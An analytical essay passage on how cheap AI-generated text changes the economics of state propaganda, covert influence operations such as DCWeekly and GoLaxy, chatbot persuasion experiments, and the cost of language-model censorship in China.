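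Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site and analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months. The researchers used those months as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing against that period would have exaggerated the effect. If staff and budget stayed the same, the cost per article fell by about 58 percent, close to the saving in the worked example. That match may be a coincidence. The operation's real costs are unknown, and Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time.

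Using a model also saved DCWeekly little writing time, because copying and pasting an article takes only a minute or two. The model's main benefit may have been access to more sources. The operators could now give a mainstream news report a cynical slant, or translate Russian state media into English. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use. The researchers' measure of the site's topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, though they call it almost twice as high. A survey of 880 Americans used ten articles about Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after. Respondents found the site equally credible in both periods, and the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones.

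Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look genuine. The operation used DCWeekly as an apparently respectable source for more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media. A person could have written a dozen stories cheaply, so the model saved little on the part of the operation that had the most effect.

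The model did make the site easier to replace. Within months of DCWeekly's exposure, several similar sites appeared under the names of other American cities. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies at least 200 new websites from CopyCop, a Russian network. It reports that the network now uses open-weight models, as Musser's calculations would predict, but has made only marginal improvements in its methods. A new site full of plausible news now costs very little, but it still starts without readers. Some sites may not need many if chatbots repeat their claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini contained material from another Russian network.

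### GoLaxy and China's opinion industry

GoLaxy is a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It appears to follow the state's security priorities, although Defense One (2025) reports that the government's direct control of the company has not been publicly confirmed. Goldstein and Benson published an archive of its leaked internal files in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

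The 399 pages describe AI personas, fake identities that a model tailors to the people they are meant to influence. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, GoLaxy had nearly 1,000 employees and kept files on at least 117 Republicans in Congress, 2,000 other prominent Americans and thousands of influencers on the political right. The company denied everything when the New York Times asked for comment. In an essay summarised in CPS-VO's *Vanderbilt Researchers Warn*, Goldstein and Benson argue that AI removes the limits of cost and scale on propaganda.

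Ohlberg (2026), however, read the GoLaxy files alongside procurement records and competitors' websites for *Outsourcing Influence*, and found that the company was short of money and struggled to create fake personas on Facebook. Western platforms had become good enough at detecting coordinated accounts that GoLaxy gave up bulk automation and began imitating ordinary users. Each persona posts from one device, at a stable internet address and in a fixed time zone, which makes it harder to catch but adds work for every new account. The marginal cost of a credible account can therefore rise even as the marginal cost of a post falls.

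GoLaxy belongs to a large industry that sells opinion monitoring and online commenting to Chinese government offices. Most of the industry's systems are still only partly automated, and Ohlberg found that much of the software is for managing human commentators. One product, Army Dog, lets administrators assign tasks to commentators, hand out talking points and track what they post. Another company advertises a "smart" commenting system whose three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

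Ohlberg expects language models to make more difference abroad, where Chinese firms have lacked staff who know foreign languages well enough. In China, the Communist Youth League has organised a network of 20 million part-time volunteers. A regime that already gets comments for free has little to gain from cheaper ones, although it might value better comments or having fewer people know about the work.

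### Hundreds of operators and almost no audience

The most detailed description of a state operation that uses AI comes from a user who asked ChatGPT to polish internal status reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) linked the account to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user wrote of "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. One draft mentioned 300 operators in one province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mainly with open-weight models they ran themselves. According to the user, one province had tried several, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

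In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which the operators had apparently launched without OpenAI's help. Musser's model predicts this outcome when a propagandist can switch to other language models.

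Very few people seem to have seen the results. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user also recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. At Musser's average of $0.44 per post, people could have written all 50,000 for about $22,000, so generating the text for free would have saved the unit very little.

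Some of the operators' other tactics may have done more harm. The user claimed that teams had filed thousands of false complaints to get a dissident's account restricted, made dozens of copies of the account to hide the real one, and posed as US immigration officials to threaten a critic. OpenAI confirmed that the account was restricted and that many copies existed, but not who was responsible. A language model can quickly draft a complaint or forge a document, but it still takes people to intimidate someone in person or put up posters near a family's home.

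The same OpenAI investigation contains a rare comparison of nearly identical AI text posted by different accounts. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed a little, but wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

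OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that AI-written text is not what makes propaganda work. But the view counts are public and fit what other investigators have found.

### What the rest of the money buys

Fake accounts and fake interactions are both cheap. Passing the text-message check to register an account costs an average of $0.08 for Facebook's parent company Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.11 for TikTok and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". In an experiment for NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), researchers paid about €252 for more than 100,000 fake interactions from over 30,000 accounts. PPC Land reported that most platforms had left the majority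 of them in place four weeks later.

These prices are for accounts that nobody has any reason to read. An operation that wants a real audience has to build believable accounts, keep them from being detected and attract followers, or pay someone who already has followers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes some of this work. OpenAI banned users who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The users had ChatGPT edit work reports about building personas with believable daily lives, maintaining backup accounts, keeping accounts separate so that Facebook would not connect them, and combining ordinary posts with paid advertising. Most of the posts OpenAI found still got little or no engagement.

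Accounts can cost a propagandist more than the writing does, as an invented example shows. Suppose an operator spends two hours building a believable persona, at $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's wage range, and the platform removes the persona after 20 posts. The persona then adds $0.55 to the cost of each post, bringing it to $0.99 with a human writer. Using a model and a reviewer, as in the first worked example, lowers this to $0.75, a saving of 25 percent instead of the 55 percent without the persona's cost. Even if the text were free, each post would still cost $0.55. If the persona survived for 200 posts, it would add about five cents to each, and the model would save 49 percent. A platform that removes accounts quickly can therefore raise a propagandist's costs more than an AI company can by charging higher prices.

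Operations can also publish through outlets that already have an audience. In February, OpenAI described a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles for African news websites under the name of Manuel Godsin, a scholar who seems not to exist. The operation's Facebook pages attracted few followers, but real news outlets published the articles. The Rybar user drafted proposals for campaigns in Africa that included paid articles in French-language media, a network of local agents and large public events. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That would buy well over a million human-written posts at $0.44 each, so the money was clearly meant for other things.

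Campaigns also have management costs, since operators need instructions, clients want progress reports, and managers have to check that the work was done. Language models reduce some of these costs. The Chinese teams used ChatGPT to edit their reports, and the contractors in the June investigation asked it for code to automate logins and manage several platforms at once. But better writing in a report doesn't help a provincial official judge whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, and Musser suggests that departments rewarded for the size of their staff may not want to automate. Private firms that keep what they save have a stronger reason to automate.

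The claim that accounts, distribution and management now take most of the money is an inference, because none of these sources gives a full budget for an operation that uses AI. An older budget supports it. Musser cites reporting that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014, half of it for cash payments, probably wages for its 600 employees. Even if all of them had been writers, a 60 percent saving on writing would have cut the total by only 30 percent. For an operation of this kind, that is roughly the most that cheaper writing could have reduced *f*, Guriev and Treisman's term for the cost of convincing propaganda.

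### The operations that nobody caught

The operations that investigators catch may be the weak ones. An operation that leaves a chatbot's notes in its articles is easier to find than one that pays a careful reviewer, so careless operations are probably overrepresented among the known cases. OpenAI can observe only what people do on its own systems, and the Chinese police teams apparently did most of their work on models it cannot monitor. Its search for the Takaichi campaign probably also missed a good deal because, according to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

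Other biases make operations look stronger than they are. GoLaxy's documents include claims meant to win customers, and officials who write status reports want to impress their superiors. A careless operation can also succeed, as DCWeekly did when its yacht story reached Congress before the site was exposed. The low engagement figures are therefore good evidence that AI text does not attract an audience by itself, but weak evidence of what a well-funded state's best operation could achieve.

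Most of the evidence also comes from propaganda aimed at foreigners, on platforms the regime does not control, which GoLaxy's staff called "uncontrolled overseas environments". At home, a government can order platforms to leave its accounts alone and promote their posts, which removes much of the cost that limits operations abroad. Writing would then make up a larger share of the total cost. But in Zhanggong the writers were officials who got no extra pay for posting, so a language model would have saved the district some of their working hours but very little money.

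## Does cheaper propaganda win more belief?

Cheaper writing lets a regime publish more praise of itself, but readers won't necessarily believe more of it. Praise is evidence of good government only if a bad government would have trouble getting it.

### What praise is worth

Suppose half of all rulers are competent, and the news always praises competent rulers but praises incompetent ones with probability *q*. A reader who sees praise should then conclude that the ruler is competent with probability 1/(1 + *q*), because for every competent ruler the news praises, it also praises *q* incompetent ones on average.

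If an incompetent ruler has a 20 percent chance of arranging good coverage (*q* = 0.2), praise raises the reader's estimate that the ruler is competent from 50 to 83 percent. If an incompetent ruler can always arrange it (*q* = 1), the estimate stays at 50 percent. Cheap text moves *q* towards 1, so praise raises the estimate less.

Competent rulers lose the most from this. When *q* is 0.2, an incompetent ruler goes without praise four times out of five, and the missing praise reveals the incompetence. When *q* is 1, the same ruler always looks average. Public confidence in a competent ruler falls from 83 to 50 percent, and publishing more can't restore it, so a government with a real achievement to report can no longer convince people of it.

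Like Guriev and Treisman's model, this assumes that readers know how easily a regime can deceive them. If they are slow to notice that *q* has risen, the regime still gains. Audiences for official media have had decades of practice at judging it. Truex, who studied how Chinese readers treat the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, thinks they recognise its bias and allow for it.

People have had less practice with machine-written text, and so far its origin doesn't seem to put them off. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), everyone read the same message about a policy. Researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The AI label made no difference to how persuasive the message was. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants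 discussed either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot introduced as the product of an American or a Chinese company. The chatbot's supposed nationality did not change its persuasiveness either. But neither label identified a government with a stake in the issue, which is what gives readers reason to discount propaganda.

Readers may learn to discount AI as they get used to it. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, in which people who knew more about how AI models work were harder to persuade. A little teaching about AI can also help people resist its political persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

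### Propaganda as a signal of strength

Propaganda can help a regime without convincing anyone. Trajan's Column in Rome carries 184 carved scenes on a shaft thirty metres high, and people on the ground can't make out most of them. The historian Paul Veyne argued that they didn't need to, because the monument's excess expressed the emperor's power. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) uses Veyne's example to explain the political scientist Haifeng Huang's theory that crude propaganda deters people because only a powerful state could impose something so unpersuasive on everybody.

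Huang first tested the theory on students at a Chinese university, who had to take courses in political education. Only 8 percent said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government than other students of similar academic standing, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. Those students may have differed in some other way, such as being better judges of the government's strength.

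An experiment in April 2016 dealt with that problem by assigning real propaganda at random. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-sourcing website. One group read a gushing poem about a visit by Xi Jinping to state media. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi, and a third read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had enjoyed the state's New Year television gala. A control group read nothing.

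Reading propaganda reduced people's willingness to protest by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. It also lowered their opinion of the country and made them more eager to move abroad. The poem worsened attitudes most, cutting approval of the government by almost 9 points, while the blander report on the gala had no clear effect on attitudes. No subgroup that Huang examined came to like the regime more, not even people who had said beforehand that China needed a strong government. The effect on protest is modest and based on what people said they would do. The poem may also have made respondents more careful about admitting rebellious thoughts by reminding them of the state's power, although the survey was anonymous and ran on a US website.

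Propaganda can signal a regime's strength only if a weak regime couldn't afford it. Suppose a strong regime can spend up to 100 on propaganda and a weak one up to 30. A campaign that costs 50 proves that the regime is strong. If the cost falls to 5, both can run the campaign, so it no longer shows that a regime is strong.

Language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but the writing is seldom what impresses people. Huang's example is Xinwen Lianbo, the news programme that Chinese state television broadcasts nationwide at 7 p.m. every day. Viewers often ridicule it, but they can see that the state controls the airwaves and that nobody openly objects. A machine-written script would leave that signal intact. A flood of patriotic comments online used to show how many people a regime could put to work, but it will no longer impress readers who know that a program can write ten thousand of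 them in an afternoon. Covert posts are poor signals of state power anyway, since they work only if readers take them for the opinions of ordinary people.

Huang suggests that officials produce crude propaganda partly because it is easier to write than the subtle kind. A language model could remove that reason by making a lively article as easy to produce as a slogan. The evidence on whether subtler propaganda works better is mixed. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu analysed seven million posts that 96 Chinese state media accounts published between 2009 and 2023, and ran two large experiments. The accounts had shifted sharply towards propaganda in the form of entertainment, but it didn't attract more engagement or strengthen people's emotional attachment to the government.

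However, *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* found that rousing nationalist videos increased hostility to foreigners, an effect still present five to seven days later. Viewers also became more likely to sign a petition demanding that Japan apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. The results are compatible if it is easier to make people angrier at another country than fonder of their own government, which they deal with every day.

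### Competitive capture

*Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) shows mathematically that when a regime's challengers also manipulate the news, the two efforts don't cancel out and leave readers about as well informed as before. In the paper's model, two rivals secretly spend money to take over, or capture, news items, and whoever captures an item decides its content. Readers know how often items are captured but can't tell which ones are genuine.

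A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Honest reports on the ruler are either good or bad, and nine in ten are accurate. The reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the ruler is good. The regime turns every report it captures into good news, while its challengers turn theirs into bad news.

| Share of reports captured | Chance that the ruler is competent, after good news | Chance that the ruler is competent, after bad news |
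|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| Regime 20% | 77% | 10% |
| Regime 20%, challengers 20% | 74% | 26% |
| Regime 40%, challengers 40% | 58% | 42% |

When the challengers start faking reports too, good news loses a little more credibility, because fewer reports are now honest, and bad news loses much of its credibility. By the last row, the reader learns almost nothing from either.

This can benefit the ruler. In an earlier example, citizens revolted when they put the chance that the ruler was competent below 40 percent. Bad news would cause a revolt in the first three rows of the table but not in the last. The regime can't get this protection by faking good news alone, because bad news would remain just as credible. It needs people to suspect the critics. The arithmetic is the same whoever writes the false criticism, so a regime could protect itself by publishing fakes in its critics' name.

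In the full model, reports range from mildly to extremely favourable. Each side spreads its fakes across the more favourable ones, and readers respond by treating every report beyond a certain strength as equally convincing. Exaggerating past that point achieves nothing, so a language model that writes bolder claims doesn't help a propagandist who has already reached it.

Scepticism also weakens the incentive to manipulate. Under fairly mild assumptions, the more one side captures, the less the other gains by capturing too. Alonso and Padró i Miquel find that when a source becomes cheaper for both sides to capture, at least one side will capture more, though not necessarily both. They mention bot campaigns on social media as one kind of effort the model covers, so it fits cheap text well. A regime that already controls most outlets could respond by capturing more while its challengers give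 up.

The model also explains why a reasonable person might choose biased news. Supporters of the regime will change their minds only if they hear criticism they can trust. They would distrust criticism in an opposition paper but trust the same criticism on state television, so it makes sense for them to watch state television even though they know it is biased.

### Experiments with AI persuasion

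In these models, people reason about who might be behind a message. Experiments, which measure what people do, have found larger effects than one might expect from the models.

An early experiment, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), compared AI text with real propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write others on the same subjects. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Among people who had not read an article, 24.4 percent agreed with its main claim. Agreement was 43.5 percent among those who read the GPT-3 version and 47.4 percent among those who read the original propaganda. When a person improved the instructions and chose the best of three drafts, agreement with the GPT-3 version rose to 52.7 percent. The claims were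 obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. The researchers asked about them straight after the reading.

Much larger language models are not much better at writing short political messages, such as posts and articles. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) tested short messages by 24 models on 25,982 Americans and concluded that making models even bigger would make the messages only slightly more persuasive.

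Conversations with AI models persuade people more than written messages do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word message from the same model, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with 7. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained, or about 4 points.

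The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which supports the theoretical doubts about personalised propaganda raised in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. A small open-weight model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after the researchers added a second model to pick its most convincing replies, so a regime doesn't need the best model.

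The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most effective methods would shift people's views by 16 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't, so lying did not explain the effect. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that a model asked for enough facts will eventually run out of good ones. A model defending an autocrat with a poor record would run out sooner, because it would have fewer to start with.

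In the other large study, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that remained a month later. Few people changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, a chatbot moved its candidate's opponents by about 10 points. As Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing this does not make people immune.

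The effects are largest on topics people know least about. The same team found shifts of 10 points or more on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, but only 2 or 3 points on Trump, about whom most Americans had already made up their minds. The obscure claims in the GPT-3 experiment produced an even larger effect, although that study measured how many people agreed, not how far they moved along a scale. If the pattern holds in autocracies, a regime should find it easier to change what people think about a foreign war than about the price of food.

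Researchers disagree about whether chatbots are more persuasive than human campaigners. In an experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found Claude 3.7 Sonnet no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Later models have out-persuaded human experts, at least in writing (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

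AI can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. They ran two experiments with 14,779 participants in total. In the second, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight methods tested, factual argument changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

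A regime could use the second ability to turn out its supporters, but it would struggle to convert critics the same way. Signing a petition in Britain is also easy and safe. Nobody has shown that a seven-minute conversation could get people to do something they might be fired for, or stop them from doing it.

### The missing evidence from autocracies

All the big experiments took place in democracies, and almost none tested messages in favour of a ruling regime. Experiments on AI persuasion in China have mostly dealt with topics other than whether the government rules well. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* cites one by Zhou and colleagues (2024), in which government chatbots made Chinese citizens more inclined to take part in public affairs online. That finding concerns willingness to deal with the state rather than belief in its propaganda. The conversations about government surveillance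 in *The persuasive power of large language models* come closer to a pro-regime message, but the chatbot supposedly belonged to a private company.

Results from democracies don't automatically apply to autocracies. Participants in Britain could look up opposing arguments afterwards, while a regime that censors can keep those arguments from its citizens, which should make the effects last longer. But people in an autocracy have more reason to distrust political messages and to hide their real opinions from researchers. A respondent in Moscow or Beijing who agrees with the government after talking to a chatbot might be convinced or might be cautious, and a survey would record both as persuasion.

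Huang's experiment gives reason to doubt that the effect is even positive. His participants read real propaganda in a country where they had already seen a great deal of it, and they thought less of the government afterward. A language model could write something subtler than an ode to Xi, but the text would still have to overcome readers' experience of who usually writes such things.

### Is attention the real limit?

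In Truex's interview, Roberts and Pan disagree about how much the persuasion experiments matter. Roberts finds them worrying because AI may already write more persuasively than people do, and governments could use it to make good information harder to find. She also wonders whether readers will learn to filter out the effect.

Pan doubts that the persuasive effect seen in experiments will hold outside them. Researchers pay participants to read or talk, but in real life the same people have many other things to look at on their phones. Candidates in an election will also all use the same tools against each other. She thinks people already discounted what they read before AI, and notes that many social media posts now attract comments calling them AI.

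Hackenburg and colleagues agree with much of this. They call attention a critical bottleneck, and their later study on petitions suggests that getting people to engage may matter more than choosing the right argument. Their first study contains some evidence against Pan, since participants stayed for an average of seven exchanges with the chatbot when two would have earned them their fee. However, they had signed up for a paid survey and set the time aside.

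How much propaganda moves average opinion depends heavily on its reach, as some invented numbers show. If a chatbot conversation moves people by 10 points but only one citizen in a hundred has one, average opinion moves by 0.1 points, and about 0.04 points remain after a month. A television broadcast that moves its viewers by one point and reaches half the country moves average opinion by 0.5 points. Making the chatbot's text free would change neither figure. Most of the exposed operations that used AI had tiny audiences, so Pan is probably right in the case of covert posts on foreign platforms.

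Her argument is weaker inside an autocracy. Rival campaigns can't cancel each other out where the regime silences one of them. A government that controls the platforms can also put its material in front of people, but it can't make them concentrate on it. A chatbot that people already consult for their own reasons would avoid this problem, because its users are already attentive. Both researchers see a danger in people getting most of their information from a few models, since whoever controls those models would have a great deal of influence.

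Roberts adds that targeted messages have shown no large effects on average but could still influence a few important people. It is hard to tell from average effects whether a regime could talk one union leader or newspaper editor out of a protest.

### Persuasion, distraction and doubt

A regime that wants to persuade people needs their attention and some of their trust. Cheap text provides neither, and too much of it erodes trust. Distracting people is easier because they only have to look at something else.

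Suppose there are 200 posts about a local protest, and a reader looks at 20 posts. If the regime adds 1,800 posts on other subjects and the site shows them all at random, the reader will see an average of two posts about the protest. The extra posts would cost about $800 if people wrote them, at Musser's average of $0.44 per post, and about $2 if a model did. To get the average down to 0.2, the regime would need 19,800 extra posts, which would cost $8,700 by hand and $20 by machine. Cheap text therefore makes it much less expensive to crowd out posts about a protest, which matters particularly for a local office that has to respond within hours.

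Real sites don't show posts at random, however. Most favour posts that attract comments and shares, so thousands of dull ones may go mostly unseen. Protesters can also generate posts of their own. The evidence that flooding distracts people is weaker than the evidence that AI persuades them, because researchers can count fabricated posts more easily than they can measure what readers would otherwise have noticed.

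Making people doubt everything takes even less than distracting them. The posts don't have to be good or consistent, and even a clumsy fake that readers see through may create doubt. Once people expect fakes, they can also dismiss a real video of police violence as AI-generated. Pan treats this widespread doubt as one possible outcome of cheap AI text and cites competitive capture as a reason to expect it, though she doesn't think it will be extreme.

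Widespread doubt suits a fear dictator better than a spin dictator. A fear dictator can manage with a public that believes nothing except that protest is dangerous. A spin dictator needs people to believe good news about the economy and the leader, but people who distrust all news reject the good along with the bad and rely on what they can see for themselves.

Citizens mainly see their own standard of living, on which performance legitimacy depends. The next table shows how likely a citizen who has just read praise thinks it is that the ruler is competent. It combines the example from the start of this section with the odds used earlier for the economy, which does badly one year in ten under a competent ruler and six years in ten under an incompetent one.

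| How often incompetent rulers get praise | After a good year | After a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| One time in five (*q* = 0.2) | 92% | 45% |
| Always (*q* = 1) | 69% | 14% |

While praise is hard to get, it can keep a ruler in power through a bad year, since 45 percent is above the 40 percent below which these citizens revolt. Once every ruler gets praise, it no longer prevents a revolt in a bad year. The cut-off in this example is *q* = 0.25, so a small increase in praise for incompetent rulers is enough to stop it working for any ruler.

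Distraction doesn't help much in a bad year either, because people know when they have lost their jobs. According to *Twisted tongue*, both crude and subtle propaganda have serious limits in a crisis, when dissatisfaction is growing and people expect the central government to respond.

Text can affect whom people blame for bad years, even though it can't raise anyone's wages. Suppose a regime convinces its citizens that, under foreign sanctions, even a competent ruler would have had four bad years in ten. If praise has no effect, citizens' estimate of the chance that their ruler is competent after a bad year rises from 14 to 40 percent, which is just enough to prevent a revolt. An excuse can therefore be worth more to the ruler than any amount of praise. It should also be the easiest kind of message to get across, because few citizens know much about sanctions at first hand and propaganda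 can turn people against foreigners, as the nationalist videos did.

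## How much does a language model save a censor?

An excuse protects a ruler only if nobody who knows better contradicts it in public, so a regime also has to read what its citizens write. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) looked at 100 recent job advertisements and found that Chinese firms most often offered censors about $420 to $840 a month. At that pay, the 50,000 to 75,000 censors that King and colleagues estimated for 2014 would cost between $250 million and $760 million a year, compared with at most $36 million for China's fabricated posts. The comparison mixes an old headcount with recent salaries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that autocrats have more to gain from making reading cheaper than from making writing cheaper.

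### Three ways to screen a post

The oldest automatic method is a list of forbidden words. It costs almost nothing to run, and platforms have refined it by listing combinations of words. A censor at a major Chinese search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that "concentration camp" is not sensitive by itself but becomes so next to "Xinjiang" (Batke and Edelson, *Service-Level Censorship*). Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found over 60,000 different rules on eight search platforms available in China. Somebody has to think of each rule, often after users have found a new way to say the forbidden thing. As late as 2015, posts stayed online three times as long when users replaced a banned word with one that sounded the same. By 2021 the internet companies Baidu and Tencent were checking for such homophones.

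The second method is a trained classifier. People label thousands of posts as allowed or forbidden, and the software learns which patterns separate the two groups. It then estimates the probability that each new post is forbidden. Classifiers also work on pictures, which matters because users had been hiding text in images. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history* (Xiao, 2025) describes a 2022 manual for censors at Douyin. The manual warned that "one banana and four apples in a line" could trigger the algorithm, because the arrangement resembles the photograph of a man facing four tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. It dates from the year ChatGPT came out, so a good deal of what people now call AI censorship doesn't depend on language models. But a classifier needs labelled examples, so when a new scandal breaks, people have to label posts about it before the software can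 recognise more of them.

A censor can give a language model a rule in ordinary language instead of new examples, and the model applies it to each post. Suppose a bridge collapses and someone writes, "Congratulations to the mayor on another bridge built to last." The post contains no forbidden word, and a classifier trained on older posts would probably score it as praise. A model whose instructions mention the collapse can recognise the sarcasm. If officials decide the next day that people may criticise the builder but not the mayor, the censor changes one sentence in the instructions.

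Large platforms combine these methods with human review. Baidu sells a system in which software scores every upload and, depending on the score, blocks it, slows its spread or puts it in a queue. People judge the doubtful cases, and engineers use their decisions to improve the software. Xiao reports that on Chinese platforms, a video that starts to spread may also go through up to four levels of human checks. Focusing these checks on posts that spread saves labour, because a post that nobody sees does little harm to the regime even if no censor reads it.

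### A hundred million posts a day

An example with invented volumes shows how human review can cost more than the language model. A platform receives 100 million posts a day, averaging 200 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.) A language model reads them all at $0.10 per million tokens, which costs $2,000 a day. It refers 1 percent of the posts to human reviewers, who each clear 1,000 posts in a shift for $30. Those one million posts take 1,000 shifts, so human review costs $30,000 a day.

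The cost per post is

*m* + *rh*

where *m* is the cost of having the model read a post, *h* is the cost of having a person read it, and *r* is the share that goes to a person. Here *m* is 0.002 cents and *h* is 3 cents, so a human reading costs 1,500 times as much as a machine reading. A model therefore pays for itself if it spares reviewers even one post in 1,500.

If people read everything, the platform would need 100,000 reviewers, at a cost of $3 million a day. A keyword filter is a fairer comparison. If the filter sends 5 percent of posts to reviewers, the platform pays them $150,000 a day. Switching to the language model then saves $118,000 a day, or 79 percent. Nearly all of the saving comes from sending reviewers fewer posts. Making the model free would save only another $2,000 a day.

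The price in the example is realistic for late 2026. Doubleword, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, charges $0.09 per million tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Flash to read text immediately, or $0.05 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for V4-Flash in August. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists a much higher price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a proprietary model. The table applies these prices to the example and leaves the human bill at $30,000.

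| Model and price per million tokens | Cost of machine reading per day | Share of the total bill |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, results within 24 hours, $0.05 | $1,000 | 3% |
| V4-Flash, immediate results, $0.09 | $1,800 | 6% |
| V4-Flash from its developer, August 2026, $0.14 | $2,800 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, introductory price, $0.75 | $15,000 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027, $1.50 | $30,000 | 50% |

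The cheapest option is about as slow as the human censors of 2014. A platform that wants to stop posts before anyone sees them has to pay more for immediate results.

The table leaves out the instructions, which the model has to process again with every post. Instructions of 1,000 tokens would be five times as long as the post. Providers charge less for repeated text, and at Doubleword's immediate prices the instructions would add $2,000 a day. A ten-token verdict on each post would add another $180. The model would then cost about $4,000 a day, which is still a small part of the bill.

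The assumptions about people matter more. The assumed wage is in line with advertised salaries, which come to between $19 and $38 a shift for someone who works 22 days a month. The assumed pace may be too slow. The search-engine censor interviewed in 2024 said that frontline reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day, and that the people who check their decisions review about 50,000. At 10,000 items a shift, the cost of human reviewers in the example falls to $3,000, not much more than the cost of the model. But a reviewer who works eight hours at that rate has less than three seconds for each item, which isn't long enough to think about a difficult one.

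### Accuracy is worth more than a low price

The model's accuracy determines how many posts people have to read. Suppose one post in 1,000 is forbidden and the model classifies 99 percent of both forbidden and harmless posts correctly. It catches 99,000 of the day's 100,000 forbidden posts, but it also flags 999,000 harmless ones. Reviewers get about 1.1 million posts, close to the 1 percent in the example, and nine in ten of them are harmless. If the model instead flags 5 percent of harmless posts, reviewers get about 5.1 million and the cost of human review rises to about $153,000.

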